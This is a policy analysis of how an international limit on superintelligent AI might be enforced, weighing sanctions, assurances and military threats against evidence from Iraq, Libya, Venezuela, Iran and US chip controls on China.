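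The threat of sanctions could plausibly deter a state from building dangerous AI, and perhaps so could the threat of sabotage if the state is weak. The threat of an attack is less convincing against a nuclear power. A president might sincerely believe that superintelligence could kill everyone and still hesitate to start a war over uncertain intelligence about one data centre, and the violator might count on that hesitation.

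Governments would also have to let foreign inspectors into sensitive places, including military data centres. Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Hostile governments can therefore agree to inspections when they see a common danger. However, missiles were easier to count, and neither country feared that the other might secretly build a decisive new arsenal in a warehouse.

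### Can an AI power promise restraint?

Whether threats help may depend on the kind of race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each would rather hold back if the other did too, but would race if it expected the other to. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes work by Katzke and Futerman and by Young, who think the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma because racing makes both war and loss of control more likely.

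Suppose two countries each value mutual restraint at 10, a race between them at 3, racing alone at 6, and holding back alone at 0. Each should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 43 per cent likely to do the same. Now suppose a country that held back could sabotage a rival that didn't, which raised the value of holding back alone to 2. It would then need only 20 per cent confidence, because the ability to sabotage makes trusting its rival less risky. But if racing alone were worth 12, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, even with the ability to sabotage.

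States struggle to trust a country that may soon become far more powerful than they are. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could persuade its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to end their independence. Without such assurance, an adversary might start a war to stop the United States from developing that AI. Hendrycks and Khoja write that states cannot trust rivals with superintelligence, but Patell and Guest object that this overlooks the possibility of building trust deliberately.

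A government that breaks a public promise damages its reputation, but that may not deter an aggressive government. Suppose it would gain 1,000 from world domination and lose 50 from breaking its promise. It would make the promise, wait until it had superintelligence, and then break it. A peaceful government would make the same promise, so an adversary could not tell from the promise alone which kind it faced. Penalties that matter today may also look trivial to a country that AI has made vastly stronger, which Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem. The voters who are supposed to punish a broken promise might even approve of it if their country benefited.

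Assurances also face a "type shift" problem. A peaceful president may leave office, or become less peaceful once domination is within reach, so assurances have to restrain unknown successors as well. Patell and Guest look for actions that would make domination difficult or impossible even for a government that wanted it, but the more effective ones depend on technology that does not yet exist.

They think assurances are more likely to work on an adversary that is uncertain. Suppose Chinese leaders rate the harm from American domination at 100 and the harm from a war to prevent it at 20. They would go to war if they thought domination more than 20 per cent likely. If they were sure that superintelligence would make domination possible and that the United States would get it first, American assurances would have to bring their estimate of the chance of misuse below 20 per cent to prevent war.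 If they thought each of those two conditions had a 50 per cent chance, war would not be worthwhile unless they thought misuse more than 80 per cent likely. Modest assurances might then be enough, at least until the balance of power changed again.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. He would back the promise with better intelligence and with continued investment so that neither falls far behind. Above all, he wants both countries to make their AI systems and societies hard to disable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also propose using resilience to deter conflict without disrupting American AI progress.

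Mazarr's plan is nearly the opposite of MAIM, which relies on each country's AI projects remaining visible and vulnerable. His plan offers more assurance against a surprise attack, but it would make a code harder to enforce later. He recommends hiding, dispersing and fortifying parts of the AI infrastructure, which would make it harder for foreign governments to inspect or disable if they ever agreed on limits.

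## What do sanctions and technology bans cost ordinary people?

When a threat fails to deter, governments have to carry it out or back down. Bombing kills civilians directly, as it did in Iran. Sanctions can also kill civilians, though more slowly, by causing poverty and shortages of medicine. Deaths from sanctions are hard to count because many countries under sanctions also suffer from war, repression or a failing economy.

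### An estimate of 564,000 deaths a year

*Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot, *The Lancet Global Health*, 2025) examines American, European Union and United Nations sanctions on 152 countries between 1971 and 2021. It estimates that unilateral sanctions, meaning American or European ones without parallel UN sanctions, caused 564,258 deaths a year from 2012 to 2021 (95 per cent confidence interval 367,838 to 760,677). The central estimate is 3.6 per cent of all deaths in the sanctioned countries and about five times the annual number of battle deaths.

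Rodríguez and colleagues compared each country's death rates in years with and without sanctions, after removing trends common to all countries. They also adjusted for factors including income, female schooling, democracy and war. Sanctions of any kind were associated with about 9 per cent more deaths among children under five and about 2 per cent more among people aged 60 to 80. In a country where 50 of every 1,000 children die before age five, a 9 per cent rise means four or five more deaths per 1,000 children.

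That comparison alone can't show that sanctions caused the deaths, so they tried four further methods:

- They gave more weight to unsanctioned cases that resembled the sanctioned ones. This deals only with differences that researchers can measure.
- They followed death rates before and after sanctions began. Rates were not unusual in the three years before, but infant deaths were about 6 per cent higher in the first three years of economic sanctions and 10 per cent higher after seven.
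- They tested whether sanctions predicted later deaths or deaths predicted later sanctions, and found only the first pattern.
- They used votes in the UN General Assembly as a natural experiment. The United States and Europe seldom sanction countries that vote as they do, so voting can help isolate the effect of sanctions, provided it has no other connection with health.

The last condition is doubtful, because a government hostile to the United States may also run its economy badly. Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report that most of their results hold when they adjust for trade and economic policy.

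When Rodríguez and colleagues analyzed arms embargoes and economic sanctions separately, each was associated with a similar rise in infant deaths. An arms embargo should do little harm to babies, so part of the measured effect of sanctions may come from the wars and misrule that prompt them. However, many countries face both kinds of sanctions, and in a calculation that included both, non-weapons sanctions had the stronger effect.

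### American, European and UN sanctions

American sanctions accounted for most of the measured harm. When Rodríguez and colleagues analysed the senders together, unilateral American sanctions had a statistically significant effect in six of seven age groups, while European sanctions had no significant effect in any. UN sanctions also had no significant effect in any group. They suggest that public scrutiny may make UN sanctions less harmful, and that the dollar's role in world trade may make American sanctions more harmful.

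The UN result matters most for a global code, because Iraq, North Korea and Iran were all under UN sanctions over their weapons programmes. But it is too imprecise to be reassuring, since the margin of error for deaths among children under five runs from a 10 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise.

An earlier study by Gutmann and colleagues found instead that UN sanctions did more damage than American ones, cutting life expectancy by 1.2 to 1.4 years. Sajadi, Moradi-Lakeh and colleagues (2025) pointed to that study in *Beyond national resilience*, a letter to the journal, although they called the new evidence compelling. Pintor, Suhrcke and Hamelmann (2023), in *The impact of economic sanctions on health and health systems*, also found conflicting results on which sanctions were deadlier. Nobody can yet say with confidence that enforcing a code through the UN would kill fewer people.

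Iran is a difficult case for any large estimate of the harm from sanctions. It has lived under some of the world's longest and broadest sanctions, yet Majdzadeh (2026) reports in *Life expectancy is a late signal of sanctions-related harm* that its life expectancy shows no clear break when they tightened. He thinks families and the health system absorbed much of the damage, and that it appears first in missing medicines, higher bills and interrupted treatment. A 20-year study he cites found repeated pressure of this kind but no stable effect on many of the main causes of death. His explanation is plausible, but it means a flat death rate can't count as evidence that sanctions did little harm.

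### The argument over Venezuela

Venezuela's economy shrank by nearly three-quarters between 2013 and 2020, and more than eight million people left. The United States restricted the government's borrowing in August 2017 and its oil trade in January 2019. In one paper, Mark Weisbrot and Jeffrey Sachs blamed the 2017 restrictions for more than 40,000 deaths in 2017 and 2018, but Brookings' *Revisiting the evidence* concluded that their method could not show what the sanctions had caused.

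*Identifying Economic and Migration Effects of US Sanctions* (Morales-Arilla, Santos and Partipilo Cornielles, 2026) tests whether sanctions ruined Venezuela by crippling its oil industry. If they did, the 38 municipalities with oil fields should have declined faster than the other 297. The paper compares the two groups on night-time light seen from satellites, sales of the cornflour used in a staple bread, migration to Colombia and election turnout. None of these measures worsened more in the oil areas. National output had also fallen by 37 per cent before the first financial sanctions had much time to take effect.

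The test is a good one for local damage, but it could miss damage that spreads across the whole country, which is the most important kind. Venezuela's oil income pays for imports used all over the country, so losing it would hurt towns with and without oil wells. Morales-Arilla and colleagues accept that lower export prices, at least, would have affected all regions alike.

Rodríguez (2026), in *On the implausibility of the benign sanctions hypothesis*, separately criticises an earlier paper by the same three economists. He calculates that their projections imply output would have fallen by 98 per cent without sanctions, leaving Venezuela far poorer than any country on record. *The Role of Sanctions in Venezuela’s Collapse*, from the Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR), adds his objection that they ignored changes in the oil price. CEPR, an American think tank, also funded the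 *Lancet* study, and Rodríguez has served as an expert witness in lawsuits involving Venezuela. These interests don't refute his calculations, but they are a reason for other teams to repeat them.

### Iraq's missing half-million children

The most famous estimate of deaths under sanctions was badly wrong. The UN imposed a near-total embargo on Iraq in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Iraq imported about 70 per cent of its food, and bombing in early 1991 wrecked much of the country's water and power supply.

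In 1995 researchers working with the UN's food agency surveyed families in Baghdad and suggested that sanctions had killed 567,000 children. Interviewers who went back to the mothers over the next two years could not confirm many of the deaths, and found that some had been miscarriages or stillbirths. The correction drew little attention. In 1996 a television interviewer asked Madeleine Albright, the American ambassador to the UN, about half a million dead children. She replied that the price was worth it, an answer she later regretted.

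A much larger survey seemed to settle the matter in 1999. Unicef, the UN children's agency, ran it with Saddam Hussein's government, which supplied the interviewers in central and southern Iraq. The results there showed deaths before age five rising from 59 per 1,000 births in 1990 to 116 in 1991 and 142 in 1998. An independent panel found no fault with the data. Unicef's director said that about 500,000 fewer children would have died if child mortality had kept falling as it did in the 1980s.

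Three national surveys after Saddam's fall, in 2004, 2006 and 2011, found no such jump in child mortality, and each put the rate in the late 1990s at around 40 deaths per 1,000. *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017) concludes that the government rigged the 1999 survey to turn world opinion against sanctions.

They infer this from the mismatch between the surveys, and they don't know whether officials falsified the interviews or the data entry. The later surveys had flaws too. Organisers of the 2004 survey thought mothers were leaving out dead children, so they had interviewers question every household again. In *A response to criticism of our estimates of under-5 mortality in Iraq* (2007), Blacker, Ali and Jones defended an estimate of 400,000 to 500,000 child deaths from the war and sanctions together, arguing that the 1999 data were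 coherent and that another survey supported them. But for that estimate to be right, three later surveys would all have had to miss most of the extra deaths. The demographer Tim Dyson argued for very high mortality in *Child Mortality in Iraq since 1990* (2006) but changed his mind in *New evidence on child mortality in Iraq* (2009).

Supporters of war also used the false figures. In 2010 Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, told an official inquiry that child mortality had fallen from 130 to 40 per 1,000 since the invasion, and credited the removal of Saddam. Dyson and Cetorelli find that the rate had hardly changed.

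Sanctions sharply reduced Iraq's ability to import food and medicine. Child deaths rose slightly in 1991, when war and uprisings were also under way, and Iraq then fell further behind its neighbours on child mortality. According to a health ministry analysis cited in *Causes and differentials of childhood mortality in Iraq*, health care funding fell by 90 per cent during the 1990s. Food rationing and smuggling probably prevented many deaths.

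The *Lancet* study probably does not rely on the false numbers, because the UN revised its estimates for Iraq in 2009. A government under sanctions still has a motive to exaggerate the harm they do, and the governments imposing them have a motive to understate it.

### How sanctions reach a hospital

Sanctions rarely target medicine itself. More often, they harm health by squeezing the national budget. A government that can't sell its oil has less to spend on clinics and clean water, and importers have fewer dollars to pay for drugs. *Direct and indirect effects of economic sanctions on health* covers studies that found people with multiple sclerosis in Iran faced higher bills and a greater risk of poverty. Aid cuts can do similar damage. Rodríguez and colleagues left aid cuts out of their count but cite research linking them to more deaths of mothers and infants. The American laws that seem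 to have discouraged new nuclear programmes in the 1970s worked by cutting off aid.

Some medical supplies could also be used to make weapons. In early 2001 American officials were holding up Iraqi orders that included childhood vaccines, because the vaccines contained weakened live cultures that might conceivably help a weapons programme. The officials released the vaccines after the delay became public. Any code on engineered viruses would need inspectors who could decide such cases quickly.

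Banks cause further shortages by refusing to handle legal trade, which lawyers call over-compliance. Suppose a bank would earn $500 from a payment for medicine, but sees a 1 in 100,000 chance that regulators will find a mistake and fine it $500 million. The expected loss is $5,000, ten times the fee, so the bank refuses the payment. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay even more, almost $9 billion, for handling payments linked to Sudan, Iran and Cuba.

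Caritas (2023), a Catholic aid organisation, found that banks often refused to send money for humanitarian projects in Syria and North Korea, and that delayed transfers held up payments to suppliers and staff. Suppliers may also leave a sanctioned country, and some aid agencies pull out because they can't afford legal advice, according to the Stimson Center's *The Limits of UN Security Council Resolution 2664*. Trager's proposed standards body for AI would rely partly on banks' fear of dealing with blacklisted countries, which would also make it harder to keep supplying medicine.

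### Does the humanitarian exemption work?

The main remedy is Security Council Resolution 2664, adopted in December 2022 by 14 votes, with India abstaining. It lets aid organisations make payments and deliver goods needed for humanitarian work or basic human needs, even where UN sanctions freeze the assets of the people in charge. Chatham House's *Humanitarian exceptions* (2022) called it a turning point. *Safeguarding Humanitarian Action from the Unintended Effects of Sanctions* (Debarre, 2024) reports that the EU has put similar exemptions into 34 of its 41 sanctions programmes. The United States has also extended them to most of its own.

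Within months of the resolution, banks were investigating 40 per cent fewer of the Norwegian Refugee Council's payments. One organisation in Yemen got blocked money released by explaining the rules to a bank's head of compliance. In Afghanistan, an exemption from the year before had already allowed the Red Cross to support 33 hospitals. Debarre found no reported evidence that the resolution had led to armed groups taking the aid, as some governments had feared.

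By November 2023 the trend had reversed, and the Norwegian Refugee Council was reporting a 300 per cent jump in banks' avoidance of risky business, probably because of outside events and the habits of the intermediary banks that pass payments on. Much of the evidence comes from interviews with aid organisations, which wanted the humanitarian exemption to continue, and nobody has measured the exemption's effect on deaths. The UN Security Council made it permanent for sanctions on al-Qaeda and the Islamic State in December 2024, but banks still apply it unevenly, according to studies summarised in the Global NPO Coalition on FATF's *UN Security Council Adopts Humanitarian Carve-Out*.

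Debarre suggests that governments promise not to pursue banks for agreed kinds of humanitarian business, and reduce the penalties for accidental sanctions violations. In the example above, lowering the possible fine from $500 million to $25 million would cut the bank's expected loss to $250, making the payment worth handling.

The resolution covers only asset freezes and only certain aid organisations, so it doesn't protect an ordinary company importing insulin. Exemptions can reduce the harm from a broad embargo, but they can't remove the harm that comes from making a whole country poorer, such as the loss of oil revenue that used to pay for its hospitals.

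### What people lose when a technology is banned

A ban deprives people of a technology's benefits even if every government obeys it and nobody imposes sanctions. If biologists had turned the Asilomar pause of 1974 into a permanent ban on recombinant DNA, people with diabetes would not have had human insulin made by bacteria, which American regulators approved in 1982. The ban would also have prevented the hepatitis B vaccine made in yeast, which followed four years later. No one at Asilomar could have foreseen all the benefits a ban would prevent.

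Estimates of such losses are contentious because they assume, without proof, that a technology held back by regulators would have worked. Golden Rice is a genetically modified crop meant to prevent blindness and death from vitamin A deficiency. In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman calculated that delays in approving it had led to the loss of at least 1.4 million years of life in India over a decade. Critics answered that the rice was not ready for farmers, because early versions gave poor harvests.

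A ban harms ordinary people much less when the banned technology has good substitutes. The Montreal Protocol let companies keep using CFCs in asthma inhalers until they had alternatives. Few people now miss the old refrigerators that used CFCs, but superintelligence has no obvious substitute.

To limit the loss, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing AI models and permit smaller training runs. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to train by Epoch AI's estimate, little enough that it would have needed no approval. Larger scientific models would need approval, and the treaty would forbid the most capable general ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute concedes that this would be a heavy loss. It said in 2024 that it would be tragic if humanity never built AI smarter than people,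 and that it wants to wait until developers can do so safely. Even if a delay only postpones a cure, patients who die in the meantime will never benefit from it.

### Weighing the losses against the danger

The numbers here are invented to illustrate how the comparison works. Suppose a 20-year ban on advanced AI prevents medical advances that would have saved 600,000 lives a year, about 1 per cent of the world's deaths. Suppose also that sanctions on countries that break the ban cause another 50,000 deaths a year. The total over 20 years would be 13 million deaths.

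| Deaths if the catastrophe happens | Reduction in risk needed to save as many lives as the ban costs |
|---|---|
| 8 billion (everyone) | 0.16 percentage points |
| 100 million | 13 percentage points |
| 10 million | No reduction is enough |

On these assumptions, even a small reduction in the risk of extinction justifies a ban that does great harm, while the same ban would be a poor way to prevent an ordinary disaster. The result depends heavily on how useful the technology would be. Someone who thinks superintelligence could prevent half of all deaths would estimate that the ban would allow about 600 million preventable deaths, so it would have to cut the risk of extinction by 7.5 percentage points to be justified. Many people who believe superintelligence could kill everyone also believe it could cure most diseases, so they can't consistently use the small estimate of a ban's harm.

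A ban should be judged by how far it lowers the risk, which may be much less than the risk itself. If a secret project has a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction and sanctions have a 5 per cent chance of stopping it, they reduce the risk by only half a percentage point. Sanctions cause deaths whether or not they stop the project, and even by a generous count they have failed about two-thirds of the time.

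Counting deaths also ignores who dies. Children and old people in the target country had no part in the decision to break the code, and Rodríguez and colleagues note that someone who puts individual rights first may reject sanctions for that reason alone. A defender of the code can reply that a catastrophe would kill many more innocent people. This reply is strongest when the danger is well established and the penalty is likely to work. Penalties aimed at a project's chips and funds would spare more bystanders than an embargo on a whole economy, although targeted sanctions have changed governments' behaviour less often than broad ones.

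## How can enforcement increase the danger?

Enforcement can make the world less safe, which matters even to people who would accept the deaths and lost benefits it causes in exchange for more safety. It may start a war over weapons that do not exist, or convince other governments that disarming is riskier than keeping a bomb.

### The invasion of Iraq

The United States, Britain and a few allies invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003. They publicly justified the invasion mainly by claiming that Iraq still had weapons it had agreed to give up after the Gulf War. United Nations inspectors had been back in Iraq since November. On 7 March the IAEA told the Security Council that it had no indication of renewed nuclear work there, and the Iraqis were already destroying missiles the UN had prohibited.

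The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for the weapons afterwards, reported in *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons the same year. Iraq had abandoned its biological programme in the mid-1990s, and its leaders had ordered officials to erase all evidence of it. Erasing the evidence concealed the original violation, but it also left Iraq unable to prove later that the weapons were gone.

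A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that American intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about these weapons, the Arms Control Association reported. According to Time's *No Holds Barred*, the commission found that the government had not pressed analysts to support its conclusions, but did not examine whether senior officials then exaggerated the intelligence.

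Britain's Iraq Inquiry (2016) examined how politicians used the intelligence and found that ministers had presented the threat with unjustified certainty and that military action was not a last resort. Britain's intelligence committee had been more worried about the spread of nuclear weapons and missiles in Iran, North Korea and Libya than in Iraq. It had also judged that Iraq was likely to mount a terrorist attack only if an attack on Iraq threatened the regime's survival.

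The rules on Iraq's weapons also helped to justify a war that the American government wanted for broader reasons. The Iraq Inquiry found that President George W. Bush had decided on a policy of regime change by the end of 2001. British government lawyers consistently advised that Britain could not share that aim, so ministers made disarmament their objective. Tony Blair seems to have believed that the weapons existed, so calling them simply a pretext would be unfair to him. But without a disarmament rule to enforce, he would have found it much harder to take Britain into the war.

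By the time British combat forces left in 2009, the Iraq war had killed 179 British troops, almost 4,500 Americans and more than 100,000 Iraqis, according to MPR News' *Iraq inquiry chief* (2016). A household survey by Amy Hagopian and colleagues, published in 2013, estimated about 405,000 excess deaths by mid-2011, with an uncertainty range of 48,000 to 751,000. An al-Qaeda branch that formed during the occupation later became the Islamic State.

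Iraq suffered the heaviest possible penalty for weapons it no longer had, although it was still breaking other rules. Governments that noticed this might raise their estimate of q, the chance of undeserved punishment. If the gain from violating is 100 and the penalty is 300, raising q from 10 to 20 per cent means that enforcers must punish 40 per cent of real violators to deter them, instead of 32.5 per cent.

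Defenders of the invasion can cite other findings of the Iraq Survey Group, but these support keeping up the threat of attack and the inspections much more than they support the invasion. The group found that Saddam wanted to rebuild his arsenal once sanctions ended, and that by the end of 1999 he was close to escaping them in practice. It thought that in 2003 Iraq could probably have made large quantities of mustard gas within three to six months, and suggested fear of attack as one possible reason he had not resumed production. Before the invasion, the threat had already brought the inspectors back, and France, Germany and Russia wanted to let them continue.

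A false alarm also makes it harder to act on a later true one. The Iraq Inquiry found that the British government's published case against Iraq had damaged public trust in statements based on secret intelligence. In August 2013, after Syria had used chemical weapons, Prime Minister David Cameron told parliament that the Iraq episode had poisoned public opinion. He lost the vote on joining American strikes.

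The inquiry recommended that those who assess intelligence should not also argue for a policy. The draft treaty on superintelligence by Scher and colleagues does not meet this standard, because a member could attack on evidence that it had itself judged credible. Many governments thought the evidence against Iraq was credible in early 2003.

### Libya's bargain

Libya disarmed much more openly than Iraq. In December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Muammar Gaddafi announced that he would give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. American and British experts then flew out centrifuge parts and bomb designs. Time reported that the American commission on intelligence credited the spies who had uncovered the nuclear programme. Years of sanctions also gave Gaddafi a reason to deal. The political scientists Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock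 argued in 2005 that the United States had helped by limiting its demands to changes in Libya's policy and no longer seeking to remove Gaddafi.

Libyans rose up against Gaddafi in February 2011. As his troops approached the rebel city of Benghazi, the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and a NATO-led bombing campaign helped the rebels win. They captured and killed Gaddafi that October.

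Within days of the first air strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry described the 2003 agreement as a trick to disarm Libya before invading it. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Gaddafi for handing over his nuclear equipment. In 2018 John Bolton, the American national security adviser, suggested Libya as a model for disarming North Korea. A senior North Korean diplomat, Kim Kye-gwan, answered that his country was neither Libya nor Iraq. The quarrel that followed nearly prevented the first summit between President Trump and Kim Jong Un.

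These statements cannot explain why North Korea built a bomb, because it had already tested two by 2009. They are also convenient for a government that wants to keep its weapons. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Unclear Physics* (2016), her history of the Iraqi and Libyan programmes, that Libya's state institutions were too weak to make much use of the equipment Gaddafi had bought, so he might well have had no bomb in 2011 even if he had refused the deal. A bomb might have kept NATO away, but it would have been little use against rebels in his own cities.

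It is more plausible that Libya's experience made later agreements harder to reach. Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, said in 2017 that the unfortunate lesson of Libya was never to give up nuclear weapons. Suppose a ruler values staying in power at 1,000 and the rewards of disarming at 50. The ruler should refuse if disarming raises the chance of being overthrown by more than 5 percentage points, and Gaddafi's overthrow could easily raise a ruler's estimate of that risk by that much.

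The governments that bombed Libya can fairly say they broke no promise. They had never agreed to stand by while Gaddafi attacked his own people, and such a promise would have been indefensible. But a ruler considering disarmament wants to know whether the enforcers will leave the regime alone, whatever their reasons for attacking. Libya also illustrates the problem that Patell and Guest call a type shift, because Bush and Blair made the deal and other leaders decided on the bombing. An honest enforcer can promise only that it will not attack over the weapons a country has given up, and a brutal ruler may not find that enough.

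### Chip controls and Chinese self-reliance

An enforcer can also lose power over a country by imposing sanctions. If it cuts off an essential import, the country has a reason to make its own, and the next threat to withhold that import will be weaker.

The best current evidence comes from American controls on AI chips, which have covered sales to China since October 2022. The United States set them without China's agreement, and they enforce no shared code, but they are still a useful test of how a large, wealthy country responds to losing access to a technology.

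Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has built one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates from satellite images and other evidence that its capacity grew from the equivalent of 19,000 Nvidia H100 chips in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026. The centre still has only about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

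Horinger also depends more on foreign parts than it appears to. Most of its chips are Huawei's Ascend 910C. According to a separate Epoch AI analysis of Huawei's production, investigators who took one apart found processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled such parts. The site's rapid growth is therefore partly evidence that parts got past the controls.

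The same Epoch AI analysis provides the strongest case that the controls work. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, while Nvidia makes 5.9 million. Because Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power. Huawei is mainly short of high-speed memory. With only Chinese memory, its share could stay around 1 per cent until the end of 2028. China also cannot buy the most advanced chip-printing machines, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three or four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

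DeepSeek's work with Huawei is the best evidence that the controls spurred Chinese companies to adapt. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips* reports that in April 2026 DeepSeek launched a version of its V4 model adapted for Huawei chips, and that Huawei said its chips had been used for some of the training. On 1 December DeepSeek published the software it uses to run a newer model, V4.1 Flash, for large numbers of users on Huawei's Ascend 950DT chip. Other Chinese companies can now copy this software, which makes it cheaper for them to switch from Nvidia.

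DeepSeek's figures also show that Huawei still lags behind. Each Ascend card earns only about 37 per cent as much per hour as a rival chip that DeepSeek did not name, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速*. DeepSeek did not publish what either chip costs to buy or run, so the Ascend could still be good value. The figures are also for running finished models, which is easier than training them. A Huawei-led team says it did the later stages of training for a very large DeepSeek model on at least 1,000 Ascend chips (Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter models*), but a leading model's main training run can take many times that number.

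The Chinese government wanted its own chip industry long before 2022 and made it a goal of its 2015 plan, Made in China 2025. The controls probably did more to change the behaviour of Chinese companies, which had preferred Nvidia's better chips. Nvidia supplied 66 per cent of China's AI chips in 2024, and analysts at Bernstein think its share could fall to about 8 per cent, according to a Tom's Hardware article reposted by SoylentNews. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has warned that the controls are driving Chinese developers away, though Nvidia loses sales because of them.

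The United States agreed in January 2026 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, but sales stalled. Washington required buyers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing told companies to keep Nvidia hardware mainly for their operations abroad. A government that no longer wants a product will give up little to regain access to it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* nevertheless opposes relaxing the controls, because it calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029.

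It is less clear how far the chip shortage has held back Chinese models. A study by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, finds that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, yet the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. According to the Russian technology site ServerNews, the study attributes much of this to distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The study also forecasts that American-designed chips will provide about 65 per cent of China's AI computing power in 2027, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

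On this evidence, the controls have greatly limited China's supply of chips, slowed its models much less, and given its companies a lasting reason to stop depending on American suppliers. The threat to withhold chips will probably remain powerful until about 2030. An agreement that relied on this threat for longer would be harder to enforce, because China would have its own chip factories and foreign inspectors would find their output harder to count. A shared code might do less to push countries toward making their own chips if those that complied could keep buying them, as the draft treaty and Trager's certification scheme would both allow.

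### Sanctions and repression

When sanctions leave a government short of money, its rulers can also pay the police and their supporters first, and blame foreigners for everyone else's hardship. Smuggling enriches whoever controls the border. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Saddam's government raised about $11 billion outside UN-approved channels between the early 1990s and 2003. His intelligence service ran many of the front companies that bought forbidden goods.

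In "A Hand upon the Throat of the Nation" (2008), the political scientist Reed Wood tested whether this pattern is general. He compared countries from 1976 to 2001 on a five-point scale of how widely the state used killing, torture and political imprisonment. Repression tended to be worse under sanctions, even after he adjusted for other causes, such as war and poverty. Dursun Peksen's "Better or Worse?" (2009) examined 1981 to 2000 with separate measures of disappearances, political killings, torture and political imprisonment. He found that broad sanctions did more damage than limited ones, and sanctions by several countries together did more than those by one. Even sanctions meant to improve human rights were associated with worse abuses.

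Peksen's result for joint sanctions is a problem for a global code, which would normally rely on many countries acting together. But both studies use coarse scales that do not count victims, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

Both studies also have to account for the fact that governments often impose sanctions on countries where repression is already rising. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 governments have begun a crackdown. Each of these 100 has a 40 per cent chance of facing sanctions and, with or without them, a 60 per cent chance of becoming harsher the next year. For the other 900, the chances are 5 per cent and 20 per cent. Repression would then grow in about 39 per cent of the sanctioned countries and 23 per cent of the rest, even though the sanctions had no effect.

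Jerg Gutmann, Matthias Neuenkirch and Florian Neumeier tried to remove this bias in "Precision-guided or blunt?" (2020) by using a single model to estimate both which countries the United States was likely to sanction and what happened under the sanctions. The estimated harm to political, economic and basic human rights disappeared, and women's rights seemed to improve. Their method depends on the same kind of doubtful assumption as the UN voting test in the research on deaths. Because the findings conflict, it is uncertain whether sanctions usually make governments more repressive. Nearly all the sanctions in these studies also had purposes other than stopping a weapons programme.

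If the earlier studies are right that sanctions increase repression, sanctions could also hide the programme they are supposed to stop, because repression makes it more dangerous for scientists to speak out. Much of what outsiders learned about the Soviet anthrax programme and Taiwan's reactor came from scientists who defected. Hufbauer and colleagues also found that sanctions work less often against autocracies, which suggests that a country that becomes more repressive may be less likely to give way.

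### When enforcement looks like an attack

To enforce a code by military force, a government needs maps of the other country's laboratories, weapons that can reach them, and perhaps software already hidden in their networks. The same preparations would serve for a surprise attack. Political scientists call it a security dilemma when measures that one country takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when nobody can tell preparations for defence from preparations for attack.

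A country that fears an attack may hurry to finish its weapon. The historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson found in declassified records that American officials studied ways to stop China from getting the bomb in 1963 and 1964, including sabotage and air strikes. In September 1964 Chinese leaders debated whether to test their first bomb soon or wait until they had built safer facilities further inland. Mao Zedong reasoned that the purpose of a bomb was to frighten people, so it was better to test early. China held its first test on 16 October and continued building reserve plants in remote areas. The bomb was almost ready, so the American threat can have hastened the test only slightly, but it also encouraged China to disperse its programme. A stronger example is Iraq, where the bombing of the Osirak reactor drove weapons work into secrecy.

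Data centres are already military targets in ordinary wars. On 1 March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that landed near a third in Bahrain damaged it, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). The attacks disrupted about 60 of Amazon's cloud services in the region (The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*). Bank payments and delivery apps failed. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

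Iran was not enforcing any limit on AI. Its Fars News Agency said the attack on the Bahrain site was deliberate and was over the site's role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the American military does use Amazon's cloud, including to run Anthropic's model Claude for some intelligence tasks. Amazon would not comment on Iran's claim, and no outside party has established whether the strikes affected any military work.

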